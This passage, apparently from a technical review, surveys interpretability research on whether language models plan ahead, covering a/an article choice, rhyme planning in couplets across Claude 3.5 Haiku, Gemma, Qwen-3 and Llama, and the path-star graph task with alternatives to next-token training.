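
| Model | Following word in top five | At random positions | Articles switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion parameters, English | 81.8% | 45.1% | 86.1% |
| Lucie, 7 billion, French | 94.8% | 57.0% | 74.9% |
| Minerva, 7 billion, Italian | 91.4% | 36.9% | 66.3% |

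Kim and Lee conclude that a model predicts the following word and uses its sound to choose the article. The steering results fit this, but they would also fit if the model chose the article first. By the last layers, a model has largely chosen an article, which strongly predicts how the next word begins. The linear map could have learned to use that information. The direction that Kim and Lee found by reversing the map would then partly represent the choice of "an" itself, so changing it would switch the article. In all these models, steering worked best in the last few layers, where we would expect the choice to be already made. In the 70-billion-parameter model, steering started to work only at a later layer than the one where the following word became decodable. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their probe doesn't identify the exact computation. Repeating the steering after removing whatever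 part of the direction directly favours "an" over "a" would help distinguish the two explanations.

The experiment with made-up words doesn't have this problem, because Kim and Lee changed the word itself and the article followed. The Qwen-3 experiments that held other features fixed don't have it either, because they would have revealed a supposed noun feature that only promoted "an" directly. Together, these experiments make a good case for backward planning over one token. The made-up words show that a property of the coming word can control the article, and the Qwen-3 experiments show that features for a noun the model has only inferred can too.

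The late-layer steering may have changed the last step of the same process. Features for the noun would become active first, followed by features for the article, and by the last layers a single direction would represent the choice between "a" and "an". Nobody has yet traced the whole process in one model.

Kim and Lee also asked the models whether the made-up word began with a vowel sound. Changing the word's component along the same direction had only weak and inconsistent effects on the answers. They interpret this as a difference between what a model uses when it writes and what it can report about pronunciation. A simpler explanation may be that the direction represents whether a word takes "an" more than whether it begins with a vowel sound, because they labelled words by the article that usually precedes them on Wikipedia, not by pronunciation. This distinction doesn't matter to the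 question of planning, since both are properties of a word that the model has not yet written.

### Why small models get it wrong

One reason the smallest Qwen-3 models never chose "an" is that choosing the right article reduces the training loss very little. In Hanna and Ameisen's dataset, "an" is right 23% of the time. A model that ignores the description and always gives "an" a probability of 0.23 and "a" a probability of 0.77 has a loss of 1.47 when "an" is right and 0.26 when "a" is right, or 0.54 on average. If one token in every hundred were a choice like this, and the description always determined the right article, predicting it with certainty would lower the average loss over all text by about 0.005. The reduction would be smaller in real text, because the following word is rarely certain.

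A large enough model can still learn such a skill, since the loss at each "an" is considerable. But a small model has limited capacity, and learning many other things would lower its loss more. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that a model has to learn backward planning separately for each kind of context, so it does this only after exhausting simpler ways to reduce the loss. This would also explain why the same Qwen-3 models that plan ahead to choose between "a" and "an" show little backward planning in rhyming couplets.

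Choosing an article to fit the noun after it may also take more layers than predicting the noun itself. At "is", a model has to work out "accountant" early enough for later layers to turn it into "an". After the article, it can use all its layers to predict the noun. The Qwen-3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had noticeably fewer planning features active at "is" when they failed to predict "an" than when they succeeded. The 14-billion-parameter model had many in both cases, and the two smallest models had hardly any.

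Teacher forcing makes it easier for a model to put off predicting the noun until after the article. Hanna and Ameisen, drawing on Bachmann and Nagarajan, point out that the training text supplies the right article even when the model failed to predict it. The model that gave "an" a probability of 0.2 is penalized for that mistake only once, at the article. It then reads the true "an", which rules out "bookkeeper", and can predict "accountant" perfectly.

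When the same model writes, nobody corrects its choice of article. If it samples from its own probabilities, it will write "a" 80% of the time and therefore "bookkeeper" 80% of the time, when it should write "bookkeeper" only 30% of the time. If it always takes the most probable token, it will never write "accountant". It may instead choose the noun that fits the description and write "a accountant", much as the small Qwen-3 models wrote "there are 1 dog". Well-edited training text hardly ever contains such phrases, so a model gets almost no practice at continuing from its own wrong article.

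## Rhyming couplets: does the model choose the rhyme before writing the line?

The noun that decides between "a" and "an" comes straight after the article. In a rhyming couplet, the second line's last word has to rhyme with the first line's, and it comes about eight tokens after the line break. A model that chose the rhyme at the line break would be planning much further ahead.

A model could write most of a couplet's second line without regard to the rhyme, then pick a rhyming word at the end. But if the first line ends in "grab it" and the second begins "He ate it slowly in the", few words that rhyme with "grab it" would fit. Poets avoid this problem, so the early words of a line in the training data often suit its rhyme. A model that anticipates the rhyme can predict those words slightly better, just as anticipating "accountant" helps it predict "an". The benefit is probably small, because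 many phrases can lead up to the same word.

### "Rabbit" and "habit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, according to Jacopin's *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which tests their result on open models. A cross-layer transcoder works like an ordinary transcoder, except that each feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers. Lindsey and colleagues traced back from the finished line and found features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the newline, the token that separates the two lines.

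They then suppressed the "rabbit" feature, and the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", as Maar and colleagues recount. When they suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a "green" feature found in a different poem, the model wrote "green", although it doesn't rhyme with "grab it". The swap worked only when made at the newline. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting a feature for a new word made the model end the line with that word 70% of the time.

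The suppression is the best evidence that Haiku normally uses these features, because it removes something that was already active. The injections show only that the newline can control the last word, so the 70% measures how often the model follows an injected word, not how often it plans by itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems. Their transcoder may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

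The words in between changed too. "Like a starving" leads up to an animal, while "a powerful" suits "habit" better than "rabbit". This looks like backward planning over several tokens, but the evidence is a handful of examples, and the 70% figure covers only last words. Maar and colleagues also point out that other researchers can't reproduce the experiment because the model is proprietary.

### Where open models keep the rhyme

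An open model can rhyme without storing anything at the newline, because attention can reread the last word of the first line at any later point. The same is true of the first letter in the language with only two texts.

Maar and colleagues tested both positions in their 23 models. They sorted first lines into ten rhyme families, such as lines rhyming with "light". Using 85 lines from each family, they steered between families as they had between "elephant" and "whale", again adding 1.5 times the average difference at a single token. Gemma 2 9B, for example, normally followed a line ending in "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

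Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all 23 models. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, and it did not work in Llama 3.1 8B.

The last-word result is weak evidence of planning. Making the hidden state at "brick" resemble the one at "pain" is much like editing the prompt, so even a model that chooses its rhyme only when it reaches the end of the next line would then rhyme with "pain". The newline is a better place to test because it has no sound of its own. If the rhyme depends on the hidden state there, the model must have moved information to it from the last word.

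Using a sparse autoencoder, Maar and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that is active on words that rhyme with "night" and again at the newline after a first line ending in such a word. It is not active at the newline after the second line, when there is nothing left to rhyme. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is active on the rhyming words but not at the newline after the first line.

*Where's the Plan?* tested the newline with activation patching, which doesn't depend on steering strength. Two of the prompts are identical except that the first line ends in "a sudden sense of fright" in one and "a sudden sense of fear" in the other. The researchers replaced the activations at one token of the "fright" prompt with those from the corresponding token of the "fear" prompt, then checked whether the completed line rhymed with "fear". In one successful case, the model wrote "and hoped that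 someone would appear".

They used five such pairs, with 20 completions for each. The table shows how often the line took the other prompt's rhyme when they replaced the hidden states in every layer at once:

| Model | Last word replaced | Newline replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Gemma 3 27B was the only one of the 14 models tested in which the newline clearly mattered. Five pairs is a small sample, but the gap between Gemma's 67% and the other models' results is very large.

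Replacing hidden states one layer at a time shows where the rhyme information moves. In the early layers of Gemma 3 27B, the rhyme depends on the hidden state at the last word. Around layer 30, the effect of the last word drops sharply and the effect of the newline rises, reaching 63% at layer 33. Each layer contains many attention heads, which run separate attention operations in parallel, and five heads do much of the copying from the last word to the newline. When the researchers replaced only the information these five heads copy between those two positions, the rhyme changed 57% of the time.

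The same researchers trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyme word that each model would write. They compared accuracy at the newline with accuracy at the first token of the second line. In Gemma 3, the newline's advantage at the best layer grew from 0.11 with 1 billion parameters to 0.38 with 27 billion. The newline also had a clear advantage in the largest Qwen-3 and Llama models, although replacing their newline states had almost no effect. The probes may have detected only the last word of the first line, such as "fright", and learned that models often rhyme it with "night", so a predictor given just that word might do about as well.

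Patching can also mislead in the other direction, by making a model use information that it would normally ignore. An experiment by Maar and colleagues on Gemma 3 27B avoids this problem because it adds nothing to the hidden states. They blocked attention to the last word, to the newline, or to both. The model still rhymed well when only one was blocked, but not when both were. So the newline normally contains enough information for the model to rhyme, and the last word is a second source.

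This may be a case of pre-caching. The token after the newline is the first word of the second line, and knowing that the line must end in "-ight" helps little in predicting that word. But circuit sharing could also be responsible, if the model learned to copy rhyme sounds because this helped it predict the next token at other positions. Comparing the model with one trained myopically on verse could show how much the copying depends on losses at later tokens.

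### Looking back near the end of the line

Qwen-3 rhymes without relying on the newline, and Hanna and Ameisen worked out roughly how. They had the 32-billion-parameter model write 985 first lines on 43 topics, to avoid couplets the models had memorised, and then asked each model for a second line. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% counting matching vowels, as in "craze" and "page". Smaller models did worse. After "Two hearts entwined where vows take root", the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "A love that grows in tender fruit", while the 8-billion-parameter model wrote "A love that time cannot undo".

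Hanna and Ameisen traced which features led to the rhyme in up to 100 successful couplets per model. In one couplet, the first line ends in "stayed" and the second is "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The larger models show little sign of planning at the start of such a line. About halfway through, features for being near the end of a line of verse become active. They direct attention back to the end of the first line, where other features mark the line ending. Attention then copies features for the sound "-ayed" into the second line, and these raise the probability of "laid".

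Hanna and Ameisen tested these steps by changing the features. When they multiplied the near-the-end features by five at the start of the second line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens early. Some outputs kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". On couplets that these models had rhymed correctly, making the same features strongly negative cut rhyming accuracy from 100% to below 20%. The text remained fluent, so the intervention had not simply broken the models.

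This mechanism explains why the newline matters so little in Qwen-3. The model can retrieve the rhyme from its original position when the line is nearly finished, without copying it to the newline first.

To test whether the rhyme features control the last word, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied these features by −3 at the end of the first line. They also added features for a different rhyme, taken from another couplet, at seven times their usual strength. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is substantial for models that rhyme correctly only about 60% of the time at best.

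Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning, but the evidence is fairly weak. The features describe the sound of a word already in the prompt, so changing them is similar to steering at the last word. A model that first used the rhyme just before writing "laid" could respond in the same way.

### Models below three billion parameters

Jacopin tested four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. He found features to inject by searching for ones that make particular rhyming words more likely, whereas Lindsey and colleagues had found theirs by tracing back from a finished line.

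In the experiment closest to theirs, Jacopin gave Gemma 2 2B a poem that stopped at the newline before its fourth line. The third line ended in a word such as "about". At the newline, Jacopin injected a feature for "around" and suppressed features for the original rhyme. The model then began the fourth line with "around" in 703 of 720 cases, but the rhyme usually didn't change. One line was "Around the town, she went about".

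With the injection, the number of lines with the injected rhyme rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, but some of these lines just repeated "around" at the end. When Jacopin counted only lines that didn't contain the injected word, the number fell from 17 without the injection to zero with it. In the two other models he tested this way, Llama 3.2 1B and the smallest Qwen-3, the injection did not clearly change the rhyme either.

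This shows that the injection was strong enough to affect the text, but it is not a good test of whether a plan exists. Jacopin selected features that promote a word as output, and adding one at the newline tends to make the model write that word immediately. A feature that represents a planned word might behave differently, so he also examined every active feature at several positions in one prompt for each combination of model, transcoder and rhyme. Features that promote rhyming words were hardly more common at the newline than in the middle of a line, and often less common. This search could still have missed a plan represented in some other form.

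In his last experiment, which used no features, he paired poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line. He then replaced the newline state in one with the newline state from the other, in every layer. Only Gemma 2 2B rhymed reliably enough for this test. Of 1,260 new lines, 11 used the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 without the replacement. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the experiment was large enough to detect a change in about 1.4% of lines. The replacement also didn't reduce use of the original rhyme, which appeared in 384 lines with the replacement and 357 without it.

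The newline states from the paired poems differed, so they contained some information about the last word, but Gemma 2 2B didn't use it for the rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* likewise found that no Gemma 3 model below 27 billion parameters used the newline.

Jacopin considers improvisation the simplest explanation, but calls it an inference from absence. This caution is justified because the third line's last word was still in the prompt, so the model could attend to it directly. In Gemma 3 12B, replacing the newline state had no effect, while replacing the last word's state changed the rhyme 90% of the time. A model could take the rhyme into account at every step by attending to the last word, without using the newline state. To find out whether it does, we have to examine the rest of the line.

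### Do the words in between prepare for the rhyme?

When Hanna and Ameisen steered the larger Qwen-3 models to a new rhyme, the whole second line often changed, not just its last word. The steered line diverged from the original earlier than a randomly sampled line from the same model did. These changes alone don't show that the steered line led up to the new rhyme any better.

To test for that, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the original and the steered line, then had the model complete each line while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the steered line had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often after it, but it did so about equally often after both lines. Without steering, the model still completed the steered line with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that there is no strong backward planning,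 although the results for the two largest models leaned slightly towards backward planning.

This test may miss weak preparation. The first line was still in the prompt, and the steering pushed the model towards the new rhyme, so any effect of the words in between had to be detectable on top of these two strong influences.

Maar and colleagues removed both influences. They took a second line such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", deleted its last word, and asked the model to complete it without showing it the first line. Only the remaining words could favour a rhyme with "brick". All the models produced the original rhyme more often than the other rhyme families appeared by chance. For lines written under steering, they produced the new rhyme about as often as they produced the original rhyme for ordinary lines. Maar and colleagues take this as evidence of successful backward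 planning.

The model's activations between the two rhyming words clearly contain information about the rhyme, but the topic could explain this. The last word of the first line affects what the second line is about as well as its rhyme. A line that follows "night" may well be about darkness, which makes "light" more likely even if the model isn't preparing a rhyme. Steering doesn't remove this problem, because activations averaged over lines ending in "night", "light" and "bright" carry some of the words' meaning as well as their sound.

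The model also determines where the line ends, so even without a plan it could tend to rhyme by ending the line as soon as a rhyming word fits. None of the earlier words would have been chosen to lead to the rhyme. Maar and colleagues could have tested for this by blocking the model's access to the rhyme until it was about to finish the line.

Maar and colleagues avoid the second problem in a closer study of Gemma 2 9B. After "And stood for years, enduring", the model normally prefers "every trick", but steering it towards "-ain" at the newline makes it prefer "sun and rain". The steering therefore changes its choice two words before "rain". They traced this to two attention heads that read the last word of the first line and the newline. Giving only these heads their outputs from the steered run reproduced 89% of the shift towards "sun". In three other couplets, it reproduced between 59%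 and 93%.

This is better evidence that information about the rhyme reaches earlier words. But Maar and colleagues chose mid-line positions where steering had a large effect, so the four couplets don't show how often this happens. The two heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually affect the next word only near its end.

Hanna and Ameisen found something similar in a small minority of Qwen-3 couplets. Before the model wrote "in the night", a feature for saying "night" was already active. They amplified features of this kind while models continued children's stories. Amplifying one led a model to write that a girl saw "a cat in the night", and amplifying another led to "a recurring dream". Larger models adapted the preceding words more often, but even for the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of outputs included the amplified feature's word,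 remained coherent and adapted the phrase before it.

These results suggest that open models sometimes prepare the last few words of a line, but not that they choose the rhyme first and write the whole line to fit it.

### A sound or a particular word

To set up the phrase "in the night", a model has to anticipate the word "night" and not just the rhyme "-ight", which would also fit "light". Lindsey and colleagues found features in Haiku that stood for whole words such as "rabbit", but the features in Qwen-3 mostly stood for parts of a sound. The rhyme "-ayed", for example, had separate features for its vowel and its final consonant.

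Maar and colleagues tried to steer two models at the newline towards ending the couplet in a particular word. They collected first lines that almost always led a model to end the couplet in "night", and others that led it to "light". Because the two words rhyme, steering by sound alone couldn't turn one into the other. The intervention changed how often a new couplet ended in the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B, less than steering between rhyme families did.

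They suggest that planning for particular words may emerge in larger models, which would fit the result for Haiku. The experiment used only a few first lines and one test prompt, so it is weak evidence for a trend. Still, Gemma 3 27B seems to represent more than the rhyme sound at the newline.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several respects at once:

| Experiment | Models | What changed | New rhyme or word at the end | Words in between |
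|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Word features at the newline | 70% | Suited the new word in examples |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | Sound features at the end of the first line | About 40% in the two largest | Changed, but did not favour the new rhyme |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion | Average difference added at the newline | Clear effect in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B only | Favoured the new rhyme |
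| *Where's the Plan?* | 14 models, 0.6 to 70 billion | Newline state replaced | 67% in Gemma 3 27B, 0 to 7% in the others | Not tested |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B | Newline state replaced | 0.9%, against 0.3% without it | Not tested for preparation |

Size probably explains part of the pattern. Within Gemma 3, the newline begins to matter somewhere between 12 and 27 billion parameters, and Jacopin assumes Haiku is a hundred to a thousand times larger than the models he tested. Small models also rhyme poorly, so there is less rhyming for a plan to produce. Without an intervention, Gemma 2 2B kept to its rhyme in only 28% of lines in Jacopin's patching experiment.

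But size can't be the whole explanation, since the newline matters in Gemma 2 9B and not in Llama 3.1 70B. Something about how Google built or trained the Gemma models may lead them to use it. Gemma's tokenizer keeps a comma and a newline as separate tokens, for example, while those of Qwen-3 and Llama 3 merge them into one. This difference can't be sufficient either, because Gemma 3 12B and 27B have the same tokenizer, but the newline matters only in 27B. *Where's the Plan?* leaves the cause open.

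Steering works in some model families and not in others. The difference between Gemma 3 27B, Qwen-3 and Llama is unlikely to be an artefact of steering, because patching gives the same result for these models and needs no multiplier. Steering strength could in principle explain differences between families, because Jacopin found that the vectors produced by Maar and colleagues' method differ widely in length. They are almost 30 times as long in Gemma 2 2B as in Llama 3.2 1B, so multiplying both by 1.5 may disturb the models to very different degrees.

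The choice of features matters more for comparisons with Haiku. On a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, Jacopin replaced one injected feature with another that matched the target word more closely. The largest increase in the word's probability went from 3.5 times to nearly 34,000 times, but the probability was still below 1%. Success rates can therefore differ between papers because the researchers found different features. Feature choice can't explain the null result from patching Gemma 2 2B, since that experiment replaced the whole newline state.

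Hanna and Ameisen's disagreement with Maar and colleagues over backward planning is different, because both papers tested some of the same models, including Qwen-3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters. One paper tests whether a steered line makes the new rhyme more likely while the first line and the steering are still present, and the other tests whether the line favours the rhyme by itself. A line that only slightly favours its rhyme would fail the first test but pass the second. Running both tests on the same couplets, with a control for topic and for where the line ends, would show how much the models prepare for the rhyme.

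## Where next-token training fails to look ahead, and what other objectives change

The opening words of a line of verse fit many rhymes, so a model loses little by ignoring the rhyme until late in the line. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a task in which the first choice depends entirely on the last token and can't be corrected later. The models they trained on next-token prediction did no better than chance.

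### Three arms and one choice

The task uses a path-star graph, in which several arms of equal length leave one node. Here is a small one:

```
5 → 8 → 2 → 7
5 → 1 → 9 → 4
5 → 3 → 6 → 0
```

The prompt lists the edges in random order, followed by the start and the end of the path that the model should write:

```
9 4 | 5 3 | 2 7 | 5 8 | 6 0 | 1 9 | 5 1 | 8 2 | 3 6 | from 5 to 7
```

The answer is 5 8 2 7. Each example has new node numbers and a new order of edges, so memorising graphs doesn't help.

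The task is easy to solve backwards. Only one edge ends at 7, and it starts at 2. Only one edge ends at 2, and it starts at 8, which is connected to 5. A model that traces this path before writing anything can correctly begin with 8.

Under teacher forcing, however, the model sees the true earlier nodes whenever it predicts the next one:

| True path so far | Next node | What the model has to do | Loss if it can only look up edges |
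|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | Trace the arm back from 7 | 1.10 |
| 5 8 | 2 | Find the edge that starts at 8 | 0 |
| 5 8 2 | 7 | Find the edge that starts at 2 | 0 |

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the edge look-up the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer. A model that relies on the look-up has an average loss of 0.37 on this answer. When it generates the answer itself, it chooses the right arm a third of the time and otherwise follows a wrong arm to its end.

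The loss on the first node still rewards finding the right arm, but Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this reward is too little to learn from. To get from the end node to the first node, a model has to chain several look-ups, and the loss improves only if all of them are right. Suppose there are four steps and ten possible operations for each. Only one of the 10,000 combinations predicts the first node. If each step had its own target, a learner could find the right operations separately, in at most 40 attempts. The later nodes of the path could have served as such targets, but once the model can copy them from the edge list, predicting them no longer trains it to trace an arm backwards.

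Gradient training doesn't try combinations one by one, so this is only a rough explanation of why learning fails. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that learning time grows exponentially with the number of steps, but only under assumptions about how the learner searches.

### Tests of the explanation

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested a small transformer trained from scratch, a pre-trained GPT-2, and Mamba, which is not a transformer. They trained each model on 200,000 examples of a single graph shape until it fitted them perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, accuracy was only about one divided by the number of arms. Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *Looking beyond the next token*, with accuracies of 50% for two arms, 20% for five and 5% for twenty.

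To check that the models were looking up edges, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave them a randomly chosen first node instead of the true one. The models followed that node's arm almost 100% of the time, except on graphs with many arms. In the example above, a model given "5 1" would continue with "9 4", even though the goal in the prompt is 7.

They then reversed the answer, so that the model had to write 7 2 8 5. Each node now takes one look-up, and even models trained from scratch learned the task much better. The models can therefore learn the individual steps, but they fail to learn to carry them out internally before writing the first node.

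The most direct test removes the true path from the input. In "teacherless" training, a placeholder replaces every node of the answer, and the model has to predict them all from the prompt, so it can't copy the next node. The models usually failed to fit even the training data, but on some of the easier graphs they learned to solve new examples. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) counts 5 successes in 15 experiments. In a run that Bachmann and Nagarajan examined closely, the model became accurate on the later nodes before the earlier ones, as we would expect if it was learning to work backwards from the end.

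These successes support the explanation, because the architecture stayed the same and only the training changed. But the method fails in two-thirds of experiments, so it is not very useful as a remedy.

Kitouni and colleagues had more success with a masked objective, which hides a random share of the tokens and trains the model to predict them from the rest. On two-arm graphs, the model's accuracy was 100% with this objective, compared with 50% with next-token training. When next-token training also included a reversed copy of each sequence, accuracy was 49%. Training a model to write paths backwards apparently doesn't teach it to trace them backwards internally when it has to write them forwards.

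### Is the objective or the task to blame?

Frydenlund repeated the original experiment with two million training examples and 11 runs for each number of arms from two to five, and no run succeeded. Training the model to predict only the first node also failed, even though this left no easy nodes to copy. So the first node alone isn't enough to learn from, as Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument requires, and the shortcut doesn't prevent learning by interfering with training on that node.

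Frydenlund also proved that a standard transformer, which reads only earlier positions, can represent a solution if it has enough layers for the length of the arms, so the failure is in learning the solution.

Part of the difficulty comes from how the prompt presents the graph. When Frydenlund put the question before the graph and kept each arm's edges together and in order, every run succeeded. But this version has its own easy solution, because the first node always comes a fixed distance before the end node.

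A follow-up, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025), removes that solution by mixing the edges of different arms while keeping those of each arm in order. Transformers could learn this version with ordinary teacher forcing. With fully shuffled edges, they failed on graphs of just nine nodes, even though they saw new random graphs throughout training and so could not overfit to a fixed set. Shuffling forces a transformer that reads only earlier positions to learn one rule for when the edge "8 2" comes before "2 7" and another for when it comes after.

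The same paper also finds ways to teach the fully shuffled task. One is to hide some of the true nodes during training, or replace them with random ones, while keeping the next-token loss. If the 8 is hidden in our example, the model can't predict the 2 by looking up which edge starts at 8, so it has to trace one step back from 7. After learning that, it needs only one more step back to predict the 8. This worked on small graphs, but less often as the arms became longer or more numerous.

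Frydenlund concludes that the claim of a basic flaw in next-token prediction is "unfounded, or at least extremely limited", and blames excess supervision for preventing the model from learning the task in parts. Hiding nodes keeps the next-token loss but removes part of the true prefix, which Bachmann and Nagarajan blame for the failure. The result therefore supports their diagnosis but refutes the stronger claim that models can't learn the task with a next-token loss. The success with ordered edges is a more serious problem for them, because those models learned the task even with the full true prefix.

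Neither side has fully explained why a single target is hard to learn from. Frydenlund reports that Hu and colleagues (2025) constructed parity as a path-star task. The parity task is to determine whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Changing any bit changes the answer, and such functions are very hard for transformers to learn. Frydenlund had suspected that the path-star task was hard for a similar reason, that its answer depends heavily on one token, but found little evidence for this in later experiments.

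### Success with the same loss and different data

Thankaraj and colleagues changed only the training text. In some examples, they inserted a later part of the path, between two special markers, just after the start node. For the example graph, an answer might read:

```
5 [2] 8 2 7
```

The inserted part never includes the first node, so the model has to predict the 2 before it has seen the 8. Predicting the 2 takes one step back from 7, and predicting the 8 then takes one step back from 2. Training was otherwise standard, with teacher forcing and a next-token loss on everything except the opening marker.

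The table gives accuracy on new graphs:

| Arms | Nodes per path | Ordinary training | With inserted nodes, writing normally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 100% |
| 20 | 5 | 5% | 100% |
| 2 | 10 | 50% | 50–52% |

In the last column, the models wrote no inserted nodes before answering, so on the shorter paths they had learned to find the first node internally. On the longer paths they had not, but one version reached 91% when it first wrote an intermediate part of the path and then used it. Next-token training can therefore teach a model to look ahead if the text presents the steps in a helpful order. But the researchers had to know which token was hard and where to put the hint, and nobody can mark every such place in ordinary text.

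*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025), co-written by an author of the original task, reports a much larger success. The model learns one very large path-star graph during training instead of reading a new graph in each prompt. Some training examples give a node and ask for its neighbour, while others give the end of an arm and ask for the path to it from the centre. Both transformers and Mamba succeeded on test arms whose edges had all appeared in training but whose full paths had not.

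This is surprising if a network stores a graph as a table of neighbours. In that case, the score for node v following node u would be

score = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

where Φ(u) is the vector for node u and W records which pairs of nodes are neighbours. The vectors themselves are arbitrary. To find the first node on the way to 7, the model would have to use the table once for every step, and it would face the same search as before.

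Noroozizadeh and colleagues found evidence of a different kind of storage, which in its simplest form has no table:

score = Φ(u)ᵀ Φ(v)

The vectors now encode the graph. Training places the vectors for neighbouring nodes close together, and nodes several steps apart on the same arm end up closer than nodes on different arms. In our example, the vector for 7 would be closer to the vector for 8 than to those for 1 and 3. The model can then pick the right arm with one comparison instead of a chain of look-ups.

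As the title says, it is unclear why networks store graphs this way. The researchers found this arrangement even when the training data contained no path-finding examples, and even when the arrangement was no more compact than a table. On large graphs, they had to train on each edge in both directions. They also gave the model extra positions with no text, which made the results more stable.

A language model learns many facts from repeated exposure, so this version of the task may resemble pre-training more closely than the original does. But the evidence comes from artificial graphs, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe results on similar reasoning in natural language as mixed.

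### What the failure shows about "forces"

In the path-star task, the prompt fully determines the first node, so a model must find that node to reach the lowest possible loss. Training also rewards finding it, since doing so would cut the loss on that node from 1.10 to zero. The trained models still don't find it, so a capability can be necessary for the lowest loss, and rewarded during training, without appearing in the trained model. Sutskever's argument also requires training to get close enough to the lowest loss, which it fails to do on this simple task.

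Despite this failure, next-token training can teach a model to look ahead in some cases. Large enough models learn to choose between "a" and "an", which also depends on a later word. One difference may be what the model learns from predicting the later words. After "Someone who handles financial records is an", the model still needs the description to predict "accountant", because "an" could precede thousands of nouns. The loss on the noun therefore trains the model to get from descriptions to nouns, and the model can do the same thing earlier to choose the article. In the path-star task, once the model has seen the 8, it no longer needs the 7 to predict the 2, so nothing later in the answer trains the step it needs at the beginning.

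This would fit Frydenlund's point about learning a task in parts, but nobody seems to have tested it on language. If it is right, next-token training should fail mainly where the first token is hard to predict but each later one follows easily from the token before it. Ordinary prose probably has few places where the later words are as easy to copy as they are here.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect stories are such a case. Suppose a novel presents a conflict, then a backstory, then a resolution that draws on the backstory. The novelist had to work out the backstory before writing the conflict, but a model can learn to deduce the resolution from the text before it. They conjecture that a model trained on such novels would invent conflicts and backstories at random, then force them into a contrived ending. They did not test this, and Frydenlund doubts that the failure extends to tasks without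 shuffled edges.

The path-star task also doesn't test pre-caching, because the hard node is the immediate next token. A model that found it would lower the loss at the current position, and the later positions don't need information computed in advance. These experiments did not probe the hidden states for information about later nodes, and a model that picks an arm at random could still represent the node two places later on that arm.

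### Predicting several tokens from one position

The obvious alternative is to train models on later tokens directly. In multi-token prediction, the model predicts the next n tokens from one position, without seeing the ones in between:

loss at position i = −log p₁(token i+1) − log p₂(token i+2) − … − log pₙ(token i+n)

Each probability depends only on the tokens up to position i. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) describes the version of multi-token prediction that Gloeckle and colleagues proposed in 2024. For each extra token, it adds an output head, a small component that turns a hidden state into token probabilities. All the heads take the final hidden state as input, and the model doesn't use the extra ones when it generates text.

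Training on the next n tokens changes what a perfect model must represent. In a language whose only texts are "a x y a" and "b x y b", a transformer trained only on the next token can ignore the first letter when it reaches "x". If it must also predict the token after next, it needs the first letter at "x", because otherwise the loss on that prediction can't fall below 0.69. The final hidden state at "x" must then contain information about the last token. This is guaranteed only for the next n tokens, and only for a perfect model.

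Multi-token training makes information about later tokens more likely to be decodable, but the model won't necessarily use that information to plan what it writes. The extra heads read the final layer, whose output no later position can attend to. A model could compute the letter there just for the extra head, then retrieve it again from the first position when it reaches "y".

In the path-star task, an extra head also supplies the missing targets. At the start node, the head for the token after next has to predict the 2 without the 8 as input. Frydenlund (2025) tested other simple ways to train on all the remaining nodes at once. A loss that ranked these nodes by how soon they come, and ahead of every other node, worked better than one that treated them as an unordered set.

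The Belief State Transformer of Hu and colleagues has one encoder that reads the beginning of a text and another that reads the end. According to Thankaraj and colleagues, it is trained to predict both the token that follows the beginning and the token that precedes the end. Suppose the beginning is "a x" and the end is empty, so that the token before the end is the last one in the text. If the model can use the beginning only through the first encoder's summary of it, that summary has to include the first letter. The same loss covers ends that start anywhere in the text, so it can make the summary include whatever matters for any later token, not just the next n.

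Hu and colleagues call such a summary a belief state. Ordinary next-token training doesn't guarantee that a transformer forms one at each position. The method that guarantees this needs a second encoder and, according to Thankaraj and colleagues, its own procedure for generating text.

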